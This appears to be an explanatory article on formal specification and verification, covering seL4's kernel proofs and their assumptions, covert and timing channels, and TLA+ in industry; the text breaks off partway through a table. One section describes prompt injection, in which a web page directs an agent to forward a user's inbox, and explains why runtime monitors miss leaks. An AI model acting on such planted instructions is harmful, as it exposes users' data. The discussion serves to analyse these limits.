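# Formal Specification and Its Limits for Verifying the Behavior of AI Agents

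## What a specification is and what a proof against it shows

Formal specification means writing down, in a language with exact mathematical rules, what a computer system must do or must never do. Formal verification means proving that the system complies. Both go back to work on ordinary programs in the 1960s, and engineers now use them on operating systems, compilers and cloud services. Since AI systems began to send email, edit files and run code without a person approving each step, researchers have tried to get the same kind of guarantee for them, for example that a customer's data never leaves a company or that the system never deceives its user. Their success depends on which of these requirements they can state precisely enough to prove or enforce, and on what such a proof leaves out.

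### From the wish to the machine

*The Limits of Correctness* (Brian Cantwell Smith, 1985) gives the example of a computer that administers a drug. A hospital that orders one wants its patients to recover and nobody to come to harm. This is the intent, meaning what the people who commissioned the system wanted, whether or not they wrote it down. Somebody then writes a specification, a statement in a formal language of what the system must or must not do, for example that the amount of drug in the blood must never exceed a limit. To reason about the blood, the engineers need a formal model, a mathematical description of the pump and the patient, which might treat absorption as proportional to body weight. (A formal model in this sense is not a language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) The code is the implementation, and the physical system includes a motor, a power supply, a needle,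 and a patient whose kidneys may be failing.

Proof applies to the middle of this chain. Given a specification and a formal model, engineers can prove whether the model satisfies the specification. They can also prove that the code matches the model, provided that the programming language has an exact mathematical meaning. When they lack the time or tools for that, they use conformance checking, which means testing whether the running code behaves as the model predicts, but this covers only the cases they run. The other links can't be proved this way. Engineers have to measure whether the motor turns at the speed the code requests, pharmacologists have to study whether absorption really varies with body weight, and only the hospital can judge whether a limit on blood concentration is what it wanted.

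Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, made much the same distinction for computer security. They laid out four stages: finding out what a community of users needs, expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modeling the system the community uses, and verifying that the model satisfies the requirement. They wrote that only the last stage is purely mathematical.

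Intent is hard to define partly because it seldom belongs to one person. Smith imagines a people who want peace, a president who takes that to mean a strong defense, and so on down to a technician who must write a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four on a particular wire. The program can do what the technician intended and still be wrong for everyone above. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in an early attack on program verification, opened with J. Barkley Rosser's question of how someone who offers a precise definition of another person's vague intuition intends to show that the two are the same. This can't be proved as a theorem, because the intuition is not mathematics.

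### A sorting function that returns nothing

Sorting shows this gap in miniature. Everybody knows the intent: put in a list of numbers, get the same numbers back from smallest to largest. A first specification might be

> for every list *l*, sort(*l*) is in ascending order,

where "in ascending order" means that no element is larger than the one after it. Now consider a function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no elements, so none of them is larger than its successor, and the function meets the specification. The proof takes a line. There is no error in it, and the function is useless.

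The obvious repair is to require the same elements in the output as in the input, and even that needs care. F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on quicksort for a programming language built for proofs, first states the condition in terms of membership: a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input. The tutorial admits that this is still a bit weak when elements repeat. A function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] would pass. What does the job is a condition on how often each number occurs:

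> sort(*l*) is in ascending order, and every number occurs in sort(*l*) exactly as many times as in *l*.

A sorting function's output must be ordered and must be a permutation of the input. Frade's *Verified Insertion Sort in Rocq* sets students these two conditions. In one version of the exercise, the function must return the list with a certificate, a proof that the list satisfies both.

Sorting is about as easy to specify as anything, and it still took three attempts. Smith gives a similar example with factoring. The specification requires two numbers *A* and *B* whose product is *C*, and the program, given 14, returns 1 and 14. The programmer adds that neither number may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Each correction comes from a person who looks at an output and sees that it is not what they meant. This way of repairing specifications works much less well for properties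 that are harder to recognize at a glance.

### Refinement, invariants and the tools

Large systems usually need several descriptions, from a short abstract one down to the code, and refinement connects them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the definition: one specification refines another if every behavior that the first permits, the second permits as well. The abstract description might speak of a queue, in which the first item in is the first out. The concrete one keeps the items in an array. A refinement proof maps each state of the array to the queue it stands for, and shows that no operation on the array does anything a queue could not do. After that, engineers can reason about the queue, which is easier, and most of what they establish holds for the array too. (Secrecy, as will appear, is the exception.)

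An invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach. To prove one by induction, an engineer shows that the condition holds at the start and that every step from a state where it holds leads to another such state. Suppose two programs share a printer and use a lock to take turns, and the goal is to prove that at most one prints at a time. This condition is too weak to prove by induction on its own, because it allows a state in which one program is printing while the lock is open, and from that state the second program could start printing too. The engineer has to add the condition that the lock is closed whenever either program is printing. Finding such strengthened conditions is much of the work in a serious proof.

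Model checking automatically searches the reachable states of a formal model for one that breaks a property, so nobody has to write a proof. When the tool finds one, it prints the trace, the sequence of states or actions that led there, which an engineer can read much like a bug report. But the number of states grows quickly with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combinations. Engineers therefore tend to check small instances, such as three servers where the real service has three hundred, and a clean result covers only those instances. TLA+, a specification language with a long record in industry, is mostly used in this way.

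A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, is software that checks each step of a formal proof. It can handle lists of any length and infinitely many states, which exhaustive search cannot, but a person or a program has to supply the proof. Because the assistant checks every step, a proof written by an AI counts for as much as one written by a professor. The assistant does not check whether the theorem says what was intended, so it would accept the theorem about the empty list.

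### Safety, liveness and pairs of runs

Specifications come in mathematically different kinds, and the kind decides what evidence can show a violation. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Their formal version, for a property *P* and a run σ, is

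> If σ is not in *P*, then there is a point *i* such that no continuation of the first *i* states of σ is in *P*.

A safety property is violated at a definite point in a single trace, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. One example from Clarkson and Schneider, which will matter for AI, is that the system may not write to the network after reading from a file. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request gets an answer. Every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that satisfies the property, so an observer can never conclude that it has been violated, because a missing answer may still come.

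Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of this sort is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The full correctness of a sorting program, for example, splits into the safety property "if it stops, the answer is right" and the liveness property "it stops". Safety alone is easy to satisfy. Lamport notes in *Liveness* that if no process ever enters its critical section (the part of the code that only one process may run at a time), the algorithm trivially satisfies the rule that two processes must never be there at once. An AI assistant that refuses every request would likewise comply with any list of forbidden actions.

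Secrecy fits neither kind, because it concerns what would have happened had the secret been different. Clarkson and Schneider introduced the word hyperproperty for a property like this, which belongs to a whole set of traces and which no single trace can confirm or refute. Mean response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast. Refining a system that keeps a secret can produce one that leaks it. Their example is a system that may output 0, 1, or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs reveals nothing, because either output is possible whatever the secret is. A system that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement, since it does only what the first system was allowed to do, but it leaks the secret. Someone proving secrecy therefore has to choose the definition with refinement in mind, and Clarkson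 and Schneider identified the class of hyperproperties that refinement preserves.

### Noninterference

The standard definition of secrecy comes from Goguen and Meseguer, who called it noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. To test this, delete all of the first group's commands from the history and see whether the second group's outputs change. For a single program with secret and public variables, researchers usually write the condition as a comparison of two runs. Geoffrey Smith, in *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, states it for a program *C* and any two starting memories *m*₁ and *m*₂. If =ₚ means "agree on all public variables", then

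> *m*₁ =ₚ *m*₂ implies *C*(*m*₁) =ₚ *C*(*m*₂),

provided that both runs finish. Change the secrets as much as you like, and the public results stay the same. This program violates it:

```
leak := 0
if secret is odd then
    leak := 1
```

If the program runs once with secret equal to 6 and once with 7, the public variable *leak* starts with the same value in both runs but ends as 0 in the first and 1 in the second. No line copies the secret, and the last line never executes in the run with 6, yet anyone who reads the 0 learns that the secret is even. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, use a program of this kind to explain why a check made while the program runs has trouble with secrecy. The check observes only one path, and the leak lies in the difference between two. Monitors for AI agents have the same difficulty.

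Engineers can get around it in a proof by running two copies of the system side by side and treating them as one larger system. Agreement on public outputs then becomes an ordinary property of the pair. Schneider reports in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* that existing TLA tools can verify a useful class of hyperproperties this way.

Access control, which lists who can open which file, limits the release of information but does not control what a program does with the contents afterwards, as Sabelfeld and Myers note. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, adds that it is easy to construct systems that satisfy the letter of an access-control policy and are obviously insecure. Noninterference at least specifies what people want, without prescribing a mechanism.

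### Lampson's confinement problem

The two-run formula compares only public variables, but someone watching a real machine can see much more. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a service, meaning a program that belongs to someone else, from passing a customer's confidential data to the program's owner. Such a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike a wrong answer.

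Some of the leaks Lampson describes are obvious, such as the service writing the data to its owner's files or sending a message. Less obviously, the service can encode information in the bill. A strict format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes much more drastic measures. The service can also open and close files so that their locks act as signals, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read a message from the slowdowns. Lampson called channels of this last kind covert, meaning that nobody intended them to carry information. Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop the leaks, but he judged that rule quite impractical. He also doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He suggested bounding the capacity of covert channels as an easier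 alternative to blocking them.

Timing is the covert channel verifiers encounter most often. Geoffrey Smith describes a program that in theory does the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On a server with a 16-kilobyte data cache, it took twice as long when the secret was zero, because two arrays then kept pushing each other out of the cache. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude more generally that a system protects confidential information only relative to a model of what attackers can observe. If that model omits timing, a noninterference theorem provides no evidence about whether the program leaks secrets through its running time.

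### Agents and the missing specification

An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop. The model reads a task and produces a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as sending an email with a given recipient and text. Ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to what the model reads next, and this repeats until the task is done. Some results contain text written by strangers. A web page may include an instruction to forward the user's inbox to some address, and the agent may follow it. This attack is called prompt injection, and it is possible because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. It makes Lampson's problem worse, because the party who benefits from the leak can now be anyone who wrote something the agent reads.

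Proving that a model refines its specification requires both the specification and a lower-level description of the model, and a trained network has only the second. That description is exact, consisting of billions of numbers and the arithmetic that combines them, but nobody wrote the specification. Training adjusted the numbers until the outputs scored well on a very large set of examples, and a good score on those examples does not establish how the network behaves on other inputs. Developers do publish documents on how their models should behave, but they write them in ordinary prose, with words like "harmful" that have no formal definition. Engineers can write a narrow specification after training, such as that a slight change to an image never changes the label a network gives it, and prove that some networks meet it. A specification of what an agent should do with someone's inbox would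 have to cover much more.

Tool calls are easier to specify and check because each one has a function name and arguments and passes through ordinary code before it runs. The rule "No email to outside addresses once the agent has read the payroll file" has the same form as the rule about files and networks above, and it is a safety property regardless of what happens inside the neural network.

### Does a proof say anything about the world?

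On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. Officials did not believe the warning, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. Brian Cantwell Smith used this episode to argue against the word "correctness". He argued that a program and its specification are both formal descriptions that rest on the same model of the world. A proof shows that the two descriptions are compatible, which he proposed to call "relative consistency". It does not show whether the model fits the world, and systems commonly fail because of a mismatch between the two. There is no reason to think that verifying the 1960 system would have revealed the problem with the moon. Simulation would not have helped either, because engineers build simulations from the same models.

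In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deduction applies to algorithms, which are logical structures, but not to programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that complete reliability through verification was "not even a theoretical possibility".

In the dispute that followed, a published letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, objected that Fetzer had attacked a goal nobody held, since verification never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, answers the claim that verification is impossible by separating two uses of one word, keeping "program" for a mathematical object, about which one can prove things, and using "code" for what produces signals on a device. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes the claim in a few lines. If the specification is a statement that is always true, any program meets it and the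 proof takes one inference, so verification is possible. The argument is sound, but it has the same weakness as the sorting function that returns nothing, because its specification requires nothing of the program.

A more useful reply accepts the gap and makes it visible. A theorem about a real system can take the form "if assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ hold, then the system satisfies *S*", where the assumptions might be that the processor executes its instructions as the manual describes, or that the compiler translates faithfully. Specialists can then check these one by one, by testing, by inspection, or by a further proof. If the system fails all the same, and the proof is sound, then either an assumption was false or *S* was not what people wanted. The proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 comes with a list of this kind. (It also disposes of one of Smith's lesser points, that verification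 could handle only programs of a few hundred lines.)

Whether this would have caught the mistake about the moon depends on what the specification said. If it required the system to raise the alarm only when missiles are coming, the proof would have to assume that radar echoes of a certain pattern come from missiles. An astronomer who read that assumption could reject it, because the moon can produce such echoes too. If the specification only required an alarm when the radar shows that pattern, the proof would need no assumption about missiles, and an astronomer would have nothing to check. Smith saw that designers feel pressure to write the second kind of specification, because internal signals are much easier to formalize than outside events. He also granted that trying to prove something forces people to spell out their model and often reveals mistakes.

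He rightly did not accept that the list of assumptions could ever be complete. In his example, a contract for a refrigerator specifies its temperature, power consumption, cost and volume, but nobody thinks to add that it should not fling projectiles when the door opens. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column that egdaylight quotes, also finds the main practical problem in the requirements, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements." If she is right, a flawless proof that code meets its requirements would have prevented very few of those accidents.

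## seL4, a kernel proved to match its specification

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake anywhere in it can leave everything else on the machine unprotected. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that the C code of one kernel, seL4, does only what its specification allows. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* that this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose kernel. Manufacturers have since built seL4 into aircraft equipment and electric cars. Its developers publish both their assumptions and the faults that turn up, so seL4 is a good case for judging how useful such a proof is in practice.

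### Microkernels and capabilities

Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, far too many for a complete proof. A microkernel contains only the functions that need full access to the hardware. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs, and the kernel isolates them from each other so that a fault in one need not crash the rest. In 2009 seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, calls it "the assembly language of OSes" because it comes without a file system, networking or drivers. He also reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so leaving out a feature reduces the effort by more than that feature's share of the specification.

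Programs on seL4 access objects, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, through capabilities. A capability is a token that identifies one object and carries certain rights to it. For example, a camera program that has a capability to send pictures to the display but none for the network cannot address the network. A program can pass on a capability with the same rights or fewer, and can revoke it later. Whoever builds the system decides which capabilities each program starts with, and the kernel enforces that decision even if it is a poor one.

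### From specification to binary

The original proof connects three descriptions of the kernel inside the proof assistant Isabelle. The abstract specification uses sets, lists and functions to describe the effect of every call a program can make, and is 4,900 lines long. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote it as a prototype in the programming language Haskell, ran real programs on it, and used a tool to translate it into 13,000 lines of Isabelle. The third description is the C code, which the team wrote by hand for speed.

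Scheduling shows how the three differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification searches a set of queues from the highest priority to the lowest, and the C code does the same with pointers and arrays. Klein and colleagues proved two theorems:

> The executable specification refines the abstract specification.
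>
> The C code refines the executable specification.

Together these imply that the C code refines the abstract specification, a result the team calls functional correctness. For each theorem they defined a relation *R* between concrete and abstract states that represent the same situation, and then showed, for every step the kernel can take:

> If *R*(*s*, σ) holds and the concrete kernel can move from *s* to *s*′, then the abstract kernel can move from σ to some σ′ such that *R*(*s*′, σ′) holds.

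So if the two kernels start in matching states, they stay matched however long they run. Most of the work went into invariants, of which the team proved more than 150. One is that a capability for replying to a program exists only while that program is waiting for a reply.

The proof models programs running on the kernel as arbitrary changes to whatever memory they are allowed to write. The theorem therefore covers all programs, even malicious ones, and nobody needs to know anything about a program to rely on the theorem. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to confine an AI agent, since nobody can write down everything an agent might do.

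Functional correctness also rules out whole classes of common bugs. According to the 2010 version of *seL4*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, if the assumptions hold, the kernel never writes past the end of an array, never follows a null pointer, always returns from a call, and never crashes because a program passed it invalid input.

In 2009 the proof stopped at the C code, so users had to trust the compiler, a program of several hundred thousand lines. Later work removed this assumption on some processors without verifying the compiler. Instead, separate tools prove that the particular binary it produced behaves as the C proof assumes. *The seL4 verification project*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, gives this result for Armv7 (an older, 32-bit Arm design) and 64-bit RISC-V. Compiler errors are a practical concern. *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release*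 (2026), from the seL4 Foundation, which maintains the kernel, includes a fix for a call that version 14.2 of the GCC compiler had translated wrongly on RISC-V.

### What the proof found, and its price

Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the proof about it began in earnest. The proof uncovered another 144. Most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places somebody had forgotten to update. For instance, the Arm interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but in one place the code compared the result with null instead. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Comparing the two counts is a little unfair to testing, because a few student projects are not a thorough test campaign. But even in the Haskell prototype, which the team had tested fairly well,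 simple typing errors made up a surprising share of what the proof found.

None of the defects in the C code was a flaw in an algorithm. The team had already found those while proving that the executable specification matched the abstract one. That proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in algorithms or design, such as a missing check on a program's input, and the rest made the proof easier. So the specifications contained roughly 250 mistakes, more than the code did.

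Klein and colleagues concede that, as a cynic might complain, the code now has exactly the same bugs as its specification. But they answer that the specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, uses simpler concepts, and rules out many kinds of bug.

*Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation*, an older list for developers, describes specified behavior that users may not want. Suppose a program deletes an address space (its private view of memory) and sets up a new one under the same identifier, to start afresh with different permissions. Anyone who holds an old capability for a page in the deleted space can still remove the corresponding page from the new one. Developers have to revoke the old capabilities first, because the kernel does not do this automatically. The project also tests verified code, partly to check whether the kernel's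 calls do what the developers intended. As the seL4 Foundation explains in *seL4 Proofs*, this amounts to testing the specification.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, including the prototype. The proof took about 20, of which 9 went into reusable tools and libraries and 11 into seL4 itself. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took 8 person-years, and the step from there to C took less than 3. Klein and colleagues estimated that proving a second kernel of this sort would take 6. The proof scripts ran to 200,000 lines in 2009, and Heiser puts them at well over a million now.

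The more invariants a change disturbs, the more work it takes to verify. A new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A new kind of capability, for replying to messages, affected under 5 percent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year. If software changes every week and many of the changes need repairs that large, verification will fall behind.

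### Integrity and confidentiality

Functional correctness would also hold for a kernel whose specification let every program read every other program's memory. The team therefore proved security properties of the specification, and because the C code refines it in a suitable way, these carry over to the code. They start from a policy, a list of which component may read from, write to or communicate with which other. Integrity means that no component changes anything without authority. Leaving out special cases, such as a message delivered to a program that is waiting for one, the theorem has this form:

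> If the capabilities in state *s* conform to policy *P*, and a call by component *A* takes the system from *s* to *s*′, then *P* gives *A* authority to write everything that differs between *s* and *s*′.

This is a safety property, whereas confidentiality is a form of noninterference and compares two runs. Let ~ mean "agree on everything that the policy lets domain *D* read", where a domain is a group of programs with its own share of processor time. Then, again simplified,

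> *s*₁ ~ *s*₂ implies *s*₁′ ~ *s*₂′,

where *s*₁′ and *s*₂′ are the states after the next step. Whatever secrets other domains hold, *D* finds the same things in memory. A third theorem, on availability, prevents one component from interfering with another's access to resources. It depends on an unusual design decision: the kernel never allocates memory of its own accord, so a program that wants the kernel to create something must supply the memory for it.

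The theorems apply only to correctly configured systems. Integrity between two components requires that neither has write access to the other. Confidentiality is guaranteed between domains, but not between programs in the same domain. To reduce mistakes, developers can describe the distribution of capabilities in the capDL language. On some configurations, a program proved to follow that description sets up the machine.

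The policy can also permit information to travel from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C* but never directly from *A* to *C*. Engineers use this to make *B* a firewall or an encryption component. The kernel then guarantees that every message from *A* to *C* goes through *B*, but it doesn't control what *B* lets through. An AI agent in a component with access to both an inbox and the network could mail the whole inbox to a stranger without contradicting any of these theorems.

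### What secrecy demanded of the kernel

The abstract specification lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready. This caused no problem for functional correctness, but a C scheduler could refine the specification and still violate confidentiality by letting a secret decide which program runs. For the confidentiality proof, the team had to write a version of the specification that settles such choices in advance.

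They also had to restrict how the kernel shares out time. Under the original theorem, each domain got fixed time slices in a fixed order, which developers compiled into the kernel. A domain with nothing to do still used up its slice, because ending it early would have leaked information to the next domain. Device interrupts were also a problem, because an interrupt meant for one domain can arrive while another is running. The original proof allowed only timer interrupts, so drivers had to check their devices repeatedly for new events.

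Few products can work with a single fixed schedule. A virtual machine, for example, needs long time slices while it starts up and short ones later, when it has to respond quickly. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, announced in June that it had implemented and verified a way for software to load a new fixed schedule at run time. Since the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), the kernel has also flushed the floating-point registers and the state of virtual processors whenever it switches domains, so that one domain's data does not remain there for the next.

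### The assumptions

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind seL4's proofs, which are the natural place to start an attack on a verified seL4 system. Several of these assumptions have already proved false in practice.

On Arm, about 340 lines of assembly code move the processor into and out of the kernel and access hardware directly. If these lines fail to save or restore a register when the kernel switches between programs, one program may see or overwrite another's data. In July 2026 the seL4 Foundation reported such a mistake, which affected verified configurations too. On Arm processors in hypervisor mode, which the kernel uses to host virtual machines, the kernel did not save a register called PAR_EL1. With careful timing, one virtual machine could change the value another was about to read from it.

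The theorems assume that the kernel is already running in a consistent state, which about 1,200 lines of boot code must produce. If this code gave a program a capability for memory that the kernel itself uses, all later steps would follow the specification, but from a starting state that the proof rules out. The developers once verified the design of an earlier version of the boot code, but the current proofs do not cover the boot code.

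The hardware must also behave as its manual describes, and nobody has proved that any particular chip does. Heiser mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. The attack could change a capability without the program executing a forbidden instruction. Overclocking and radiation can have similar effects.

Caches and address translation caused the most embarrassing failure. A processor keeps copies of recently used memory in caches, and recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones in a table called the TLB. The proof assumes that the operations that clean up these copies don't affect the kernel's behavior. This is true only if the kernel uses them correctly, and on Armv7 it did not. A program with enough authority could remove a page from its address space and then ask the kernel to clean the cache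 for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still there, so the processor raised a fault inside the kernel and the system crashed. Every version before July 2026 had this bug, including the verified ones. The proof that the kernel never crashes was sound, but it could not have revealed the missing check because cache operations never fail in the formal model.

The kernel's own memory accesses also go through address translation. The team proved conditions meant to keep this harmless, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the list of conditions is complete. The seL4 Foundation admits that users have to trust the developers not to have missed any.

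Network cards and disk controllers often use direct memory access (DMA), writing to memory without going through the processor and its protections. A driver is an ordinary program with no special rights, but it could tell its device to overwrite the kernel. The usual defense is an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified configuration takes one into account. For the theorems to hold, someone must therefore verify every driver for a device that uses DMA. This may be feasible, because drivers can be small. Heiser describes a 569-line Ethernet driver, written by a second-year student, for a controller whose Linux driver has 4,775 lines.

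The remaining assumption, which matters only for confidentiality, is that the model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers write, "We know this not to be the case."

The assumptions about the machine are a greater concern than the possibility that Isabelle accepted a false proof, because the part of Isabelle that checks proofs is small and a separate program can recheck the result.

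The seL4 Foundation reports no functional-correctness defects in verified code since 2009, and small defects in every class of unverified code, even within verified configurations. This record is less impressive than it sounds because it excludes the Armv7 crash, and a user whose machine has crashed will hardly care whether the fault was in the code or in an assumption. But the remaining faults were in the areas on the list, so a few people could search a few thousand lines for them. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that, in a later release, the developers audited this code and fixed further problems, some of which the AI company Anthropic had reported.

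### Why timing still leaks

Suppose one domain's reads depend on a secret and push some of another domain's data out of a shared cache. The second domain can then learn something about the secret by timing its own reads. The formal model contains memory, registers and the kernel's data, and the two runs agree on all of these, as the theorem requires. The model leaves out cache contents and read times, so the theorem remains true even though the secret leaks. The theorem does cover what the developers call storage channels in the kernel, which are values that one program can influence and another can read.

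Cryptographers learned to guard against such leaks by writing code whose memory accesses do not depend on the key. The Spectre flaws, published in January 2018, showed that the problem extended beyond the few sensitive programs people had mainly worried about. A modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions a program will reach and executing them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the instructions still leave marks in the cache. An attacker can train the processor to predict that a check on an array index will succeed, supply an index far out of bounds, and then use timing to recover what the processor read by mistake.

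The proof that seL4 never reads outside an array applies to the instructions a program completes, in the order the processor manual describes. Spectre exploits reads that, according to the manual, never happen. A timing channel that used to reveal how a program behaves can therefore reveal the contents of memory, even when the code is correct by any ordinary standard.

seL4 researchers are working on a remedy called time protection. Operating systems already keep programs out of each other's memory, and time protection would also keep one program's activity from changing how fast another runs. In a 2019 design that Heiser points to, the kernel gives each domain its own part of the shared cache, flushes the caches and predictors that domains use in turn, and makes every switch between domains take the same time, since the length of a flush can also leak information. This works only on processors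 that let software reset all such state.

A proof that the kernel implements time protection correctly needs a hardware model detailed enough to show what one domain can affect, but general enough to cover more than one chip. In June, Sison (2026) was still removing obstacles to such a proof in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*. In July, Sison (2026) again presented the proof as current work in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*.

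### The attack teams

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested seL4 against professional attackers in a program called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). The best-known trial involved Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers split the software on its mission computer into components and used seL4 to isolate them, with the less trusted parts inside a Linux virtual machine. The attack team started with full control of that virtual machine and could not break out of it. On a flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot on board, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the computer in the air. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter kept flying safely. In 2021 DARPA invited visitors at the hacker conference DEF CON to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised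 the seL4-based system.

These trials complement the proof because they tested the real hardware, the boot code, the drivers and the way the engineers had assigned capabilities together. But they covered only the attacks that people thought of in the time they had. The bug in cache cleaning was in the kernel throughout and went unreported until 2026. The attackers also wanted control of the aircraft, which is a matter of integrity, so their failure is weak evidence that secrets were safe.

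### The state of the proofs in 2026

Proofcraft announced two long-awaited proofs this year. The first, announced on June 29, establishes functional correctness for the mixed-criticality version of seL4 on RISC-V. In a car or an aircraft, a control loop that must never miss its deadline may share a processor with much less important software. This version can limit a program to, say, 2 microseconds out of every 10, so that even a high-priority program cannot take all the processor's time. The second proof, announced on August 21, establishes confidentiality for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design, and completes the set of security proofs for that design. The table shows the proof status of the main versions on a single processor core.

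| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armv7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Armv7, hypervisor mode | yes | no | no |
| AArch64 | yes | yes | no |
| RISC-V, 64-bit | yes | yes | yes |
| RISC-V, 64-bit, mixed-criticality | yes | no | no |
| x86, 64-bit | yes | no | no |

The proofs also exposed bugs. Two people working on the AArch64 integrity proof independently discovered that the kernel could undo a program's changes to a virtual machine's timer, and the mixed-criticality proofs revealed several more bugs. The developers are now porting the mixed-criticality proof to AArch64.

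Nobody has yet verified seL4 running on several cores at once, which is how most modern computers run. Proofcraft is working on a setup in which each core has its own copy of the kernel. The 32-bit x86 version and the x86 virtualization features have no proofs. Every Arm board that seL4 supports has had a verified configuration since late 2025, but the HiFive Unleashed is the only RISC-V board in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* that has one. A buyer of a product that "uses seL4" therefore needs to know the version, chip and configuration options to tell whether the proofs apply.

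Unverified configurations of seL4 can have serious bugs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash in an unverified multicore configuration, a kind of bug that functional correctness excludes. Version 16 fixed a worse bug on x86 that let a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it together make the kernel run code of their choosing.

The developers never promised that even a fully verified configuration would be secure in general, and wrote in the 2010 version of *seL4* that "our proof does not mean that seL4 is secure for all purposes." They explained that they had proved functional correctness, and that proving security would first require a formal definition of "secure", which depends on the application. They added that security, taken seriously, involves the whole system, including the people in it.

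## TLA+ in industry and the gap between design and code

A cloud service has far more code than seL4 and changes far more often, so a proof like seL4's would be out of date before anyone finished it. Many of the service's most dangerous mistakes are also in the design, in how hundreds of machines coordinate while some are failing. Engineers at Amazon, Microsoft, MongoDB and elsewhere therefore write a formal model of the design alone, usually a few hundred lines long, and rely on testing for the code. This takes weeks instead of person-years, but it doesn't show whether the code follows the design, and several serious failures have occurred where it did not.

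### How a TLA+ specification works

The language most of these engineers use is TLA+, which Leslie Lamport designed. A specification in TLA+ starts with a list of variables. A state gives each variable a value. The author then writes a condition for the first state, usually called *Init*, and a description of the permitted steps, usually called *Next*. A prime marks the value after a step, so *x*′ = *x* + 1 means that the step increases *x* by one. The whole specification has the form

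> *Init* ∧ □[*Next*]_vars

This means that the first state satisfies *Init* and every later step either follows *Next* or leaves the variables unchanged. The specification allows unchanged steps because a step in another system appears in it as a step in which nothing happens, as Metadata's *Composition and Modular Verification of TLA+ specs* (2026) explains.

*Next* is normally a list of actions joined by "or". Each action is atomic, meaning that nothing else can occur partway through it. The author decides how much to put into one action, and putting in too much can hide a bug.

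TLC, the usual model checker for TLA+, starts from every state that satisfies *Init*, explores every step that *Next* permits from each state it reaches, and checks the invariants along the way. It normally explores shorter runs first, so the failing trace it prints is as short as possible. TLA+ also has a proof assistant, TLAPS, but according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), until recently almost everyone used the model checker instead of writing proofs.

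*Who checks the model checkers?* (Konnov, 2026) reports that people were still finding nontrivial bugs in TLC and in Apalache, another checker for TLA+, in early 2026. Konnov's tool FuzzTLA generates random specifications, runs both checkers on them and compares the verdicts. Such comparisons are an important safeguard because TLC has no small proof-checking core like Isabelle's.

### Amazon's first ten systems

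Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began using formal specification in 2011. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) reports that they had used TLA+ on ten large systems by then, and gives details for components of these systems. *Communications of the ACM* published a version of the paper the next year. Engineers can also write specifications in PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+.

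| Service | Component | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804, PlusCal | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimizations |
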